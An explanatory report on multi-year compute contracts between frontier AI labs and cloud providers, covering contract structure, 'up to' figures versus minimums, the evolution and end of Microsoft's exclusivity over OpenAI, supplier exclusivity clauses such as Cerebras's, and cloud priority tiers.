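# Exclusive and long-term compute contracts between frontier AI labs and cloud providers

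## What does an AI lab buy in a long-term compute contract?

In a long-term compute contract, an AI company rents processing capacity from another company for several years. "Compute" covers the chips that train and run AI models, and the power, network and buildings those chips need. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, rent most of the compute they use. The two biggest renters are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), an investor-focused tally of signed contracts, puts OpenAI's share at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. The tally counts every "up to" figure at its maximum, so the two labs must pay less than these totals.

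### The parties

Most of this money goes to the largest cloud companies, called hyperscalers, which are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. AIStockWire estimates that Oracle and Microsoft each hold about $300 billion of the contracts and Amazon holds $248 billion. All of Oracle's total comes from OpenAI.

Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The best known is CoreWeave, whose *2025 Annual Report* lists 43 data centers and a backlog (revenue under contract but not yet earned) of $66.8 billion. The company's contracts averaged five years, up from four a year earlier. Much younger firms now sign similar contracts. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years, and *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a six-year contract between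 Anthropic and Volta, which had only just launched. The industry measures data centers by the electric power they can draw, since power limits how many chips a site can run. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt.

SpaceX fits neither group. It is Elon Musk's rocket company, and it rents its own chips to Anthropic while running an AI division that competes with Anthropic.

That overlap is common. In its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, Anthropic called its relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex". Forlini (2026) explains in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that all three supply Anthropic, compete with it, own part of it and buy its models.

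### Why labs rent

Building AI infrastructure is expensive, even for companies this size. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in October 2026 that each gigawatt costs about $50 billion. At that price, the 5 gigawatts that Amazon may supply Anthropic under their current deal would cost $250 billion to build. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

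Long-term contracts are also far cheaper per year than short-term ones. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sorts the prices that suppliers disclose by contract length. CoreWeave charges about $40 million per megawatt per year for contracts of three to six months. IREN receives a little over $20 million on three-year contracts, and prices on five-year contracts range from $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Before running costs, a supplier would recover Huang's building cost of $50 million per megawatt in fifteen months at the short-term price, but would need between about two and a half and just over five years at the five-year prices. The comparison is rough because the contracts differ in chips and in what the supplier provides, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

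Paying short-term prices can reduce the profits of a lab that has run out of long-term capacity, as Anthropic's accounts show. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic attributed the change mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year compute, and to $2.0 billion of charges for a donation program.

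A supplier would accept less than half the price because it has to raise the money to build, and lenders and investors are easier to persuade when a customer is bound for five years. CoreWeave told its shareholders that it ties its spending directly to long-term contracted demand, and it secured about $18 billion of debt and equity in 2025 on that approach. Oracle also had to raise money for its OpenAI contract, which it declared fully funded only in November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

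A lab also buys time. New sites are slow to build, so a lab that wants chips this year has to get them from a company that already has a site with power. Of Anthropic's commitments, $213.8 billion depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or include termination rights. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that to fall due by the end of September 2027. Until new capacity arrives, a lab has to divide its existing compute between training its next model and serving customers of its current one. When demand for Anthropic's coding product jumped, the company raised prices for its heaviest business users, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership*.

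Anthropic wants to depend less on its competitors and has begun a program called Anthropic Direct to set up data centers as an alternative to renting from cloud companies. Under the current plan, Anthropic will still rent the compute. Its partners will find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion over five years, according to Forlini's reading of the prospectus.

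### Announcement, master agreement, order form

A compute deal usually has several layers, and the public mostly sees the top one.

The press announcement gives the contract's total value, its length in years and perhaps its capacity in gigawatts. It is written for investors and customers, and ordinarily neither company could use it in court to demand payment or chips.

The master services agreement is the underlying general contract between the two companies. It sets out when the supplier may suspend service, what counts as a material breach (a violation serious enough to let the other side end the contract if it isn't fixed in time), how much either side can claim in damages, and who may see whose data. It can do all this without obliging the customer to buy any compute.

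A lab typically commits to buy compute in an order form, a shorter document signed under the master agreement. The order form names the type and quantity of chips, the site, the price, the start date and the length of the term. Two companies may sign many order forms under one master agreement, each with its own dates and its own exceptions to the general rules. The master agreement alone therefore doesn't show how much the lab has agreed to buy. A public announcement gives the size of the deal, but the figure may be inflated and the general rules are left out.

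Securities filings provide some of the missing information. A company that sells shares to the public must describe its large commitments, so outsiders know much more about Anthropic's contracts than about OpenAI's. OpenAI had no public filing of its own when AIStockWire made its count. The tracker relied on suppliers' filings and company announcements, and found no statement of whether OpenAI can cancel contracts worth $688 billion.

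### Ways of paying, and what "up to" means

The simplest way to buy compute is on demand. The customer rents chips by the hour and can stop at any time, but the supplier doesn't guarantee availability, so the customer has to wait if every chip is busy. This suits a small company testing an idea, but a lab that needs tens of thousands of connected chips for months cannot plan around such uncertain supply.

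Under a reservation, the supplier sets aside a stated amount of compute for one customer for a stated period. Suppliers commonly include a take-or-pay clause, which requires the customer to pay for the capacity the supplier makes available, whether or not the customer uses it. If the supplier makes K megawatts available at a yearly price of p per megawatt, the customer owes p × K for the year.

In a minimum commitment, the customer promises to spend at least M over the whole term on any mix of services the contract allows, rather than to buy particular chips. If it spends S, it pays the larger of M and S. When S is less than M, the payment that covers the difference is called a true-up. Sean notes that Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon both include a true-up.

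An "up to" figure is the most that the customer might spend. The contract may also set a large minimum, a small one or none.

These numbers can be far apart, as a hypothetical contract shows. A lab and a cloud company announce a partnership worth "up to $50 billion over five years". Their master agreement lets the lab order up to 1,000 megawatts at $10 million per megawatt per year, which comes to $50 billion if the lab orders the full amount for all five years. The lab also promises to spend at least $25 billion over the term. So far it has signed one order form, for 400 megawatts on take-or-pay terms, which costs $4 billion a year and $20 billion in total.

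If the lab never orders more than its 400 megawatts, it pays $20 billion for them plus a $5 billion true-up to reach the $25 billion minimum. It pays the same amount even if it switches off half of the chips. If it takes all 1,000 megawatts from the first day, it pays the maximum of $50 billion. The lab has no duty to order the other 600 megawatts, and the cloud company has no duty to keep them free unless a clause reserves them.

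Delivery dates also affect how much the lab pays. CoreWeave says its committed contracts start either on a fixed date or when it delivers the capacity. Suppose the 400 megawatts arrive a year late. If the five-year term begins at delivery, the lab still pays $20 billion for that capacity, but later. If the order form fixes both the start and end dates, only four years remain and the lab pays $16 billion. The $25 billion minimum may also fall, depending on the contract's wording.

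If the master agreement also let either side end the whole arrangement on 90 days' notice after the first year, with no minimum commitment surviving the exit, the firm part of the deal would shrink to 15 months of 400 megawatts, or $5 billion. The two companies could still accurately announce a deal worth "up to" $50 billion.

Announcements often mix minimums and maximums. When Anthropic and Amazon extended their partnership in April 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion over ten years to secure up to 5 gigawatts. Because the spending figure is a minimum and the capacity figure is a maximum, dividing one by the other does not give a meaningful price per gigawatt.

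Totals for a single company vary just as much depending on what they include. On the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Forlini put the company's commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. Using the same document, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave at least $475 billion for cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion with chip leases. A week later Anthropic stated a total of $895.4 billion, and on November 10 it stated about $900.9 billion. The November figure includes an estimated $451.2 billion of payments on leases that had not started by the end of September. AIStockWire points out that some of these leases can still fall through if the landlord fails to get financing or permits.

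### The main deals in late 2026

The table uses the most recent figure for each deal. OpenAI's amount with Amazon is AIStockWire's $248 billion total for both labs minus Anthropic's $110.0 billion. The SpaceX terms come from Anthropic's November 10 filing, as reported by the Chinese business site TMTPost in *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). "Not stated" means the source in the last column does not include the information.

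| Lab | Supplier | Amount | Term | Floor or ceiling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | about $300 billion | Not stated | Not stated | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Not stated | Floor, as announced | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Amazon | about $138 billion | Not stated | Not stated | AIStockWire |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave and Cerebras (separate contracts) | $42.4 billion together | Not stated | Not stated; partly cancelable | AIStockWire |
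| Anthropic | Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Floor | Sean |
| Anthropic | Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Floor | Sean |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Floor | Sean |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 | Ceiling | TMTPost |

### What the contract leaves open

A lab that signs for 400 megawatts wants computing capacity and some say over what happens to the chips. No contract can spell out that say in full, because the drafters cannot list everything that might happen over five years, including chip defects, heat waves, power cuts, new laws and sudden changes in what models need.

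The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of ownership on this problem in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They separate two kinds of right over an asset. Specific rights are those the contract spells out, such as "the customer may use these chips until June 2031". Residual rights, or residual control, are the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. When it costs too much to list every specific right, one party can acquire all the rights except those the contract gives away. Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding these residual rights.

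In their model, two firms invest in their relationship before they decide how to use their assets. The original contract cannot fix those later decisions, because nobody can describe them well enough in advance, so the owner of each asset makes them. The other firm can offer money for a different choice, but if the two don't agree, the owner's choice stands. Ownership therefore matters even when the two sides always reach a deal, because it shapes the terms. It also opens the way to hold-up, where one side uses the other's dependence to extract better terms.

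In the third summer of the invented contract, a heat wave forces the cloud company to cut power to a quarter of the building for two weeks. The order form promises the lab 400 megawatts and sets a refund for outages, but the contract has no clause on which customer loses power first, so the cloud company decides. It may choose fairly, or it may keep its own products running and pay the lab the refund.

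The theory needs some care when applied to rented chips. Kahn writes that hyperscalers own the data centers and processors that Anthropic's models run on, but there is often more than one owner in the chain. Microsoft rents some of its processors from other companies, and the building may belong to a landlord who has never dealt with the lab. Each owner holds residual control over what it owns. Courts also fill some gaps in contracts with general rules of law, regardless of who owns the asset. And a lab has practical control over much that it does not own. Anthropic wrote the software that assigns its work to chips at different suppliers, so a supplier may know little about which jobs matter most within the capacity Anthropic rents.

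"Who controls the compute?" is therefore too blunt a question to put to a contract. Control over rented chips consists of several powers, and different parties can hold them at the same time:

- The power to exclude rivals. A supplier may forbid the lab to buy compute elsewhere, or a lab may forbid the supplier to serve its competitors. A right of first refusal is a milder version, under which the supplier gets the chance to take new business before anyone else may have it. Microsoft held such a right over OpenAI's compute until October 2025. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, it remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, though OpenAI may now serve its products to customers on any cloud.
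- The power to direct use, meaning to choose which programs run on the chips from hour to hour. Accountants ask a related question when they decide whether a contract counts as a lease.
- The power to rank users in a shortage. Anthropic warns its investors that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", and the heat wave above is a small case of it.
- The power to cut off, by suspending the service for a time or ending it for good. For a lab with millions of users, even a short suspension would be serious.
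- The power to leave. Anthropic can end its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a material breach and fails to repair it. Either side of the SpaceX deal can walk away without any breach, on 90 days' notice, once an initial period has passed; Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, dates the first possible notice to January 2027.
- The power to reopen terms. On paper neither side can change a signed contract alone, yet the parties to these contracts rewrite them all the time. Anthropic signed its current agreement with Google in March 2026 and the two had amended it repeatedly by October. Between one version of Anthropic's prospectus and the next, a week apart, the stated commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. What matters is which side needs the change more, and what it can threaten if the other refuses.

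## How did Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI work, and why did it end?

From July 2019 to January 2025, OpenAI had to get its computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This arrangement is the clearest known case of a supplier being able to exclude rivals. The two companies have rewritten it three times since, and Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity each time. Outsiders know the terms mostly from company announcements and from *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Microsoft was also a defendant, and the suit made many of its internal emails public.

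Microsoft's exclusivity combined two rights, though press coverage often treats them as one. The first limited where OpenAI could buy compute, and the second limited where it could sell its models. The first kind of limit prevents a lab from renting Amazon's chips, even for a private experiment. If only the second applies, the lab can train a model on Amazon's chips but cannot offer it through Amazon's cloud.

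Limiting where a lab can sell access to its model also limits where it can buy some of its compute. The model runs on chips each time a customer uses it, so if customers can reach it only through Azure, the lab needs Azure's chips to serve them.

| Agreement | Where OpenAI could buy compute | Where OpenAI could sell its models |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Azure as primary cloud, others allowed | No known limit |
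| July 2019 | Azure only | Microsoft had a commercial license, and an exclusive one to the GPT-3 model from 2020 |
| January 2025 | Anywhere, if Microsoft declined new business first | API on Azure only |
| October 2025 | Anywhere, with $250 billion more promised to Azure | API products on Azure only, with one exception; other products on any cloud |
| April 2026 | Anywhere | Any cloud, but Azure first |

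An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models mostly access those models through an API.

### From a donation to an exclusive contract

OpenAI started out on Amazon's cloud. The technology news site GeekWire reviewed more than 200 of the court documents and found a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 that described the terms of the Amazon deal as $50 million of computing for $10 million of committed funds. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's CEO, told Musk that Amazon had become difficult over the conditions, especially the marketing OpenAI had to do in return. He had negotiated what he called a $50 million compute donation from Microsoft, spread over three years. Microsoft wanted a famous customer for Azure, its cloud service, which was trying to catch up with Amazon's. In November 2016 the companies announced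 that Azure would be OpenAI's primary cloud.

The word "primary" left OpenAI free to use other providers, and it soon did. In 2017 it wanted 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft executive, told the company's CEO, Satya Nadella, that the project would cost too much to consider. OpenAI took it to Google.

By early 2018 Microsoft's managers were asking what they got out of working with OpenAI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning an interchangeable source of chips. He also worried that OpenAI might leave for Amazon and criticize Azure as it left.

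The 2019 agreement dealt with both complaints. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option for a second billion, and received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial license to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI got money and a supplier with a strong reason to build for it, but if Microsoft found its next project too expensive, it could no longer take the work to Google, as it had done in 2017. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, expected the cloud revenue to far exceed the return on the investment itself, which OpenAI's unusual structure capped.

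Scott had changed his view by then. In June 2019 he wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he saw how far Google was ahead of Microsoft in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Hood to explain why he wanted the deal.

### What each side feared

The exclusive contract restricted OpenAI, but Nadella described it as a burden on Microsoft too when he testified in May 2026. According to GeekWire's account of the hearing, he called the investment a "one-way door". He said Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it sent scarce machines to OpenAI and accepted that its own AI teams would go without them. He also said Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core technology and taking on a "massive dependency" on OpenAI.

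Nadella had an interest in saying this, because Musk's lawyers were arguing that Microsoft had profited from the partnership at the expense of OpenAI's charitable mission. Testimony about Microsoft's sacrifices and risks helped its defense. But an email from well before the trial supports what he said about dependence. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had put Microsoft's software on its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft later outgrew it. The evidence about diverted machines is thinner, since it rests on his testimony, but it fits with Zander's refusal in 2017 and with how long Microsoft's managers had been counting the cost of OpenAI's machines.

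OpenAI's main worry was running out of compute. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and in mid-January 2023 Altman texted Nadella that the company was "so out of capacity" that users were having a bad experience. Two weeks later he reported six million daily users, the most the system could handle. OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

Exclusivity kept OpenAI from asking Google or Amazon for chips, but the messages do not prove that this caused the shortage. Microsoft may have supplied all it could, and the other two may have had no large block of chips to spare. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later wrote that the company had relied on one compute provider three years earlier, and that having several now gave it resilience and "compute certainty".

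Each company had committed itself to the other before it knew how large the business would become, a situation Grossman and Hart analyzed. OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft chose to build computing capacity, and Microsoft had given up machines and research time for technology that another company developed.

### January 2025: a right of first refusal

The first change came on January 21, 2025, the day OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers. Microsoft (2025) said in a blog post that it was replacing its exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal. It also gave OpenAI approval to build additional capacity, primarily for research and training, so under the old terms OpenAI had needed Microsoft's permission even to build for itself.

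In return, OpenAI made a new Azure commitment, which Microsoft called large without giving a figure. The change loosened only the limit on buying compute, and the API remained exclusive to Azure under a contract that ran to 2030.

To see how a right of first refusal usually works, suppose a lab has given one to its main cloud company and now wants another 400 megawatts.

1. The lab obtains a firm offer from a rival supplier, for example five years at $10 million per megawatt per year.
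2. Before it signs, the lab shows the offer to the cloud company that holds the right.
3. The cloud company has a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, to match the offer.
4. If it matches, it gets the business. If it declines, the lab may sign with the rival, normally on the terms it disclosed. A change that makes the offer worse for the lab sends everyone back to step 2.

Microsoft described its own right in one sentence, without saying how long it had to answer or which terms it had to match.

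A right like this can deter rivals even if the holder never uses it, because a serious bid costs money. The rival has to find a site, secure power, reserve chips and pay engineers and lawyers. Suppose this costs $20 million, winning would bring a profit of $200 million, and the rival has a one-in-four chance against its other competitors. The bid is worth $50 million on average, which is more than it costs, so the rival bids.

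Now give the main cloud company a right of first refusal, and suppose it would match two out of three winning bids. The rival's chance falls to one in twelve and the bid is worth about $17 million, less than it costs to prepare. In general, a rival bids only if

(1 − m) × q × V > c

where m is the chance that the holder matches, q is the chance of winning otherwise, V is the profit and c is the cost of bidding. If nobody bids, the holder has nothing to match and can ask for a higher price.

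V is likely to shrink as well. A company that has run the lab's programs for years knows better than an outsider what the work costs. It will match a rival's offer if the price is profitable and let the contract go if the price is too low, so the rival tends to win the contracts it has underpriced, a problem economists call the winner's curse.

However, the effect depends heavily on m. If everyone expects the holder to decline, the right deters hardly anyone. By 2025, OpenAI's plans had outgrown what Microsoft wanted to finance. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* put OpenAI's infrastructure commitments at $1.4 trillion and noted that OpenAI hoped eventually to add $1 trillion of capacity a year, far more than Microsoft would want on its balance sheet. In the summer of 2025, Google reached a deal to run OpenAI's services on its cloud (Foley 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI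 Amend Their Agreement Again*). Microsoft still held its right then, so it presumably declined the business or waived the right.

Amazon is a more likely example of a bidder that the right held back. GeekWire found in Amazon's filings that Amazon and OpenAI had signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2023, and suggested that Microsoft's right was probably one reason they did not make a deal sooner. They signed their first large contract, worth $38 billion over seven years, six days after the right ended. Companies seldom write a contract like that in six days, so Amazon was probably negotiating while the right was still in force. If so, the right delayed the signing but did not discourage the bid. For most of the time since May 2023, the obstacle had been Microsoft's older, complete exclusivity.

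### October 2025: the right ends and the API stays

Microsoft and OpenAI signed their next agreement on October 28, 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that it had contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services and that Microsoft no longer had a right of first refusal to supply its compute.

OpenAI needed an agreement that autumn because it wanted to change its corporate structure, which required Microsoft's approval under the terms of Microsoft's 2019 investment. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on the change, so Microsoft could ask for a lot in return. Microsoft gave up a chance at all of OpenAI's new business and got a contract covering a very large part of it. This was a small loss if Microsoft did not want to build everything OpenAI asked for. According to Axios, BNP Paribas analysts told clients that the commitment should calm fears that Microsoft was leaving hundreds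 of billions of dollars to others. Jason Ader of the investment bank William Blair pointed out that Azure would now have to compete for more of OpenAI's work.

Microsoft had reduced its duty to build for OpenAI, but the trade made its cloud business depend heavily on OpenAI's ability to pay. In its results for the last three months of 2025, Microsoft reported that its backlog of cloud orders had more than doubled to $625 billion, and OpenAI accounted for 45 percent, or about $281 billion. Foley writes that this worried some investors who doubted that OpenAI would become profitable.

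The limits on selling changed less. OpenAI could now develop some products jointly with other companies. API products developed this way had to run exclusively on Azure, while non-API products could run on any cloud. As an exception, OpenAI could give US government national security customers API access on any cloud. OpenAI could also now release some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so customers could run those models outside Azure.

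Microsoft's API exclusivity and its exclusive license were to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level at which AI matches or exceeds human reasoning across a wide range of tasks. Under the previous contract, OpenAI's own board could have declared AGI and cut Microsoft off from later models. The October agreement required an independent expert panel to confirm the declaration. It also extended Microsoft's license to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided, but it still set no fixed end date for the exclusivity.

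### The Amazon deal and the dispute over sales

On November 3 OpenAI signed the $38 billion contract with Amazon for the use of "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia chips, as Fortune (2025) reported. The contract was only for compute, and the part of Microsoft's exclusivity that covered compute purchases had ended.

The second Amazon deal, on February 27, 2026, combined buying with selling. OpenAI (2026) announced these terms:

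- OpenAI would spend another $100 billion with Amazon over eight years, on top of the original $38 billion. It committed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium, the AI chip that Amazon designs itself.
- Amazon became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform with which businesses build and manage AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).
- The two companies would develop a "Stateful Runtime Environment", which keeps track of an agent's earlier work and connects it to tools and data. Amazon's customers would get it through Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models.
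- OpenAI and Amazon would develop customized models for Amazon's own customer-facing products.
- Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

Only $15 billion of the investment was due at once, on March 31. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, gives the conditions for the rest. Amazon may buy the remaining $35 billion of shares at any time, but it must buy them if OpenAI reaches certain milestones or lists its shares on a US stock exchange. The obligation lapses if neither has happened by the end of 2028. The milestones and the definition of a material breach are blacked out in the published contract.

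GeekWire also found that Amazon's $35 billion commitment ends if its collaboration agreement with OpenAI ends. Amazon did not file the collaboration agreement or the cloud contract, so outsiders cannot tell what would end the collaboration agreement, or whether OpenAI would then still owe the $100 billion under the cloud contract.

OpenAI's purchase of Trainium capacity did not break any promise to Microsoft, which confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI on the day of the deal that OpenAI could commit to compute elsewhere (Microsoft, 2026). The dispute was over what Amazon would be allowed to sell.

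In that statement, Microsoft and OpenAI said Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs. A stateless API answers each prompt without any context from earlier exchanges, whereas a stateful system carries that context forward. The October announcement had covered "API products" in general, without this distinction. Amazon and OpenAI could argue that a stateful product was free to run on Amazon's cloud if Azure's exclusivity covered only stateless APIs.

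The distinction is hard to apply because an agent with a memory still has to call the model at every step, and those calls can be stateless. The surrounding software can store the history and send it with each new prompt. Microsoft and OpenAI had said in their statement that any stateless calls resulting from a collaboration with another company, including Amazon, would run on Azure. Under a strict reading, Amazon could host the agent's memory and tools, but the model would have to run on Azure. The 2 gigawatts of Trainium would then have been used much less for the product they were partly meant to serve.

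The announcements also appeared to conflict over Frontier. The joint statement kept it on Azure, as one of OpenAI's own products, but OpenAI's announcement with Amazon listed it among the uses for the Trainium capacity. GeekWire understood the arrangement to mean that Amazon would sell Frontier while Microsoft hosted it, which is one way to reconcile the two.

On March 18 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against both companies. Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026) passed the story on but could not immediately verify it. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, as quoted by Jackson (2026), in *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?*

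Outsiders cannot easily judge how strong Microsoft's case was. The press reports described a contract that required all access to OpenAI's models to go through Azure, but under the October announcement, products other than APIs could run on any cloud. Either the contract was stricter than the public summary, or the newspaper's sources described it loosely. Microsoft had also weakened its position in February, 19 days before the reported threat, by agreeing to a statement that partnerships like Amazon's were "always contemplated" and that Microsoft was excited to see the results.

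Even a lawsuit with an uncertain outcome could have cost OpenAI the $35 billion, because a court order stopping the joint product might have led to the end of the collaboration agreement on which the money depended.

### April 2026: exclusivity for sale

Rather than sue, Microsoft agreed on April 27, two months after the Amazon deal, to let OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology also became non-exclusive, though it still runs through 2032.

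Microsoft got several things in exchange. Each company had been paying the other a share of certain revenues. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presents as what OpenAI gave up to end the exclusivity. OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap that The Information reported to be $38 billion, according to GeekWire.

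The payments also no longer depend on how OpenAI's technology develops. Under the October terms, both the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusivity would have ended if a panel found that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft gave up an exclusive right that could have expired at an unknown time and received income with a known end date, so its concession was smaller than the headlines suggested.

Microsoft also kept the right to have OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the capabilities they need. Taken literally, both conditions must hold, so Microsoft would keep its priority if it could support a product but chose not to. Foley reads the clause as applying when Microsoft is either unable or unwilling, which makes more commercial sense. The announcement does not specify how long a product must be on Azure before it may appear elsewhere. A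 six-month wait would matter far more to Amazon than a one-day wait, which would have almost no effect.

Foley explains the change as official approval of what was already happening, since OpenAI had deals with both Google and Amazon by then. This explanation is convincing for the sale of models through Amazon, but less so for the purchase of compute, which Microsoft had permitted since October. Foley's colleague Wes Miller, an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, thought the amendment would also distract regulators who worried about Microsoft locking customers in. Another colleague, David Berry, thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while it worked with Anthropic.

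The two limits seem to have ended for different reasons. Microsoft gave up the limit on buying because OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft was willing to finance, and Microsoft valued a guaranteed $250 billion more than first claim on the rest. The limit on selling ended six months later, after Amazon had offered OpenAI $50 billion and a large group of business customers in a deal that was hard to fit within the old terms. Neither company has said that the threat of a lawsuit led to the April amendment, but the order of events makes it likely.

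OpenAI still cannot place all its business where it likes. It has committed to spend $250 billion on Azure and cannot spend that money with another supplier, so the commitment partly replaces exclusivity. OpenAI also promised Amazon that no other outside cloud company would distribute Frontier. An amendment between OpenAI and Microsoft could not cancel that promise, since Amazon was not a party to the amendment.

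### Promises that bind the supplier

A supplier can also promise a lab not to work with the lab's competitors, and the Microsoft contracts include somewhat similar terms. In October 2025, OpenAI listed among the changes to its agreement that Microsoft "can now" pursue AGI alone or with other companies, so an earlier agreement had evidently restricted this. Microsoft also accepted a compute limit on any models it develops if it uses OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone has declared AGI, though the limit is far above the size of the systems used to train today's leading models. These terms restrict Microsoft's own research, but they are not evidence that it ever had to turn away cloud customers.

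A clearer example is Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips for running AI models at high speed. In January 2026 it announced a contract to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of compute for more than $20 billion. In the prospectus for its share sale that May, Cerebras (2026) warned that some of its customer agreements, including the one with OpenAI, restrict it from "supporting, collaborating with, and/or selling certain products and services" to named competitors of those customers, and that this may keep it from doing business with leading AI companies.

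The warning does not name the competitors. Anthropic and Google are obvious candidates, but that is a guess. The word "certain" also leaves open the possibility that Cerebras can sell some products to a company on the list but not others.

Cerebras had clear reasons to agree. The OpenAI contract was worth about 40 times its 2025 revenue of $510 million. Two related customers in the United Arab Emirates had provided 86 percent of that revenue, and Cerebras needed others. OpenAI also lent it $1 billion to expand production. OpenAI holds a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares at almost no cost. If OpenAI meets all the conditions for receiving them, those shares would be worth about $6.2 billion at the offering price of $185. In 2019 Microsoft was far larger than OpenAI and could demand exclusivity from it, but in this deal OpenAI was the stronger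 party and Cerebras accepted the restriction.

Amazon also obtained exclusivity from Cerebras. In March 2026, the two signed a preliminary agreement to put Cerebras machines in Amazon's data centers. Its exclusivity terms are already binding, but Cerebras does not describe what they cover. Amazon also supplies Anthropic. If Anthropic is on OpenAI's list, Amazon's right to run Anthropic's models on those machines will depend on the wording of the two contracts.

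For now, such a clause can take only a modest amount of compute away from OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI's whole contract with Cerebras covers 750 megawatts, while Anthropic has arranged for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon alone. A rival that cannot buy from Cerebras loses access to especially fast chips, but it can still rent large amounts of compute elsewhere.

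## Who decides what runs on reserved chips, and who is served first in a shortage?

OpenAI can now buy compute from anyone, but after signing a contract it still depends on the supplier to deliver the machines and then not interfere with their use. Once a lab has received reserved machines, it normally chooses every job that runs on them. When new machines are scarce, the supplier has far more say over who gets them, and it may want them for its own products.

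### Priority tiers in the public cloud

Cloud companies rent out the same machines on different terms, which determine who loses a machine when demand rises. The cheapest tier is spare capacity. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, calls its spare machines Spot Instances, and customers save up to 90 percent by using them, according to its guide *Best practices for Amazon EC2 Spot*. In return, AWS may preempt a job, meaning take back the machine it is running on, with two minutes' notice. AWS does this mainly to use the capacity for something else, but *Spot Instance interruptions* also lists maintenance, the retirement of old hardware and a market price above the customer's stated maximum. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure sell spare capacity on similar terms and have traditionally given only about 30 seconds' notice.

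AWS's on-demand customers pay full price and may have to wait for a machine, but AWS does not take a running one from them to serve somebody else. AWS warns that a surge in on-demand requests can interrupt spot jobs. It advises customers who lose spot machines not to switch to on-demand ones, because the new requests may displace more of their own spot machines.

A capacity reservation holds machines for one customer. A "reserved instance" sounds similar, but at Azure, and in its regional form at AWS, it is only a discount for committing to one or three years. A customer with the discount may still find that no machine is available.

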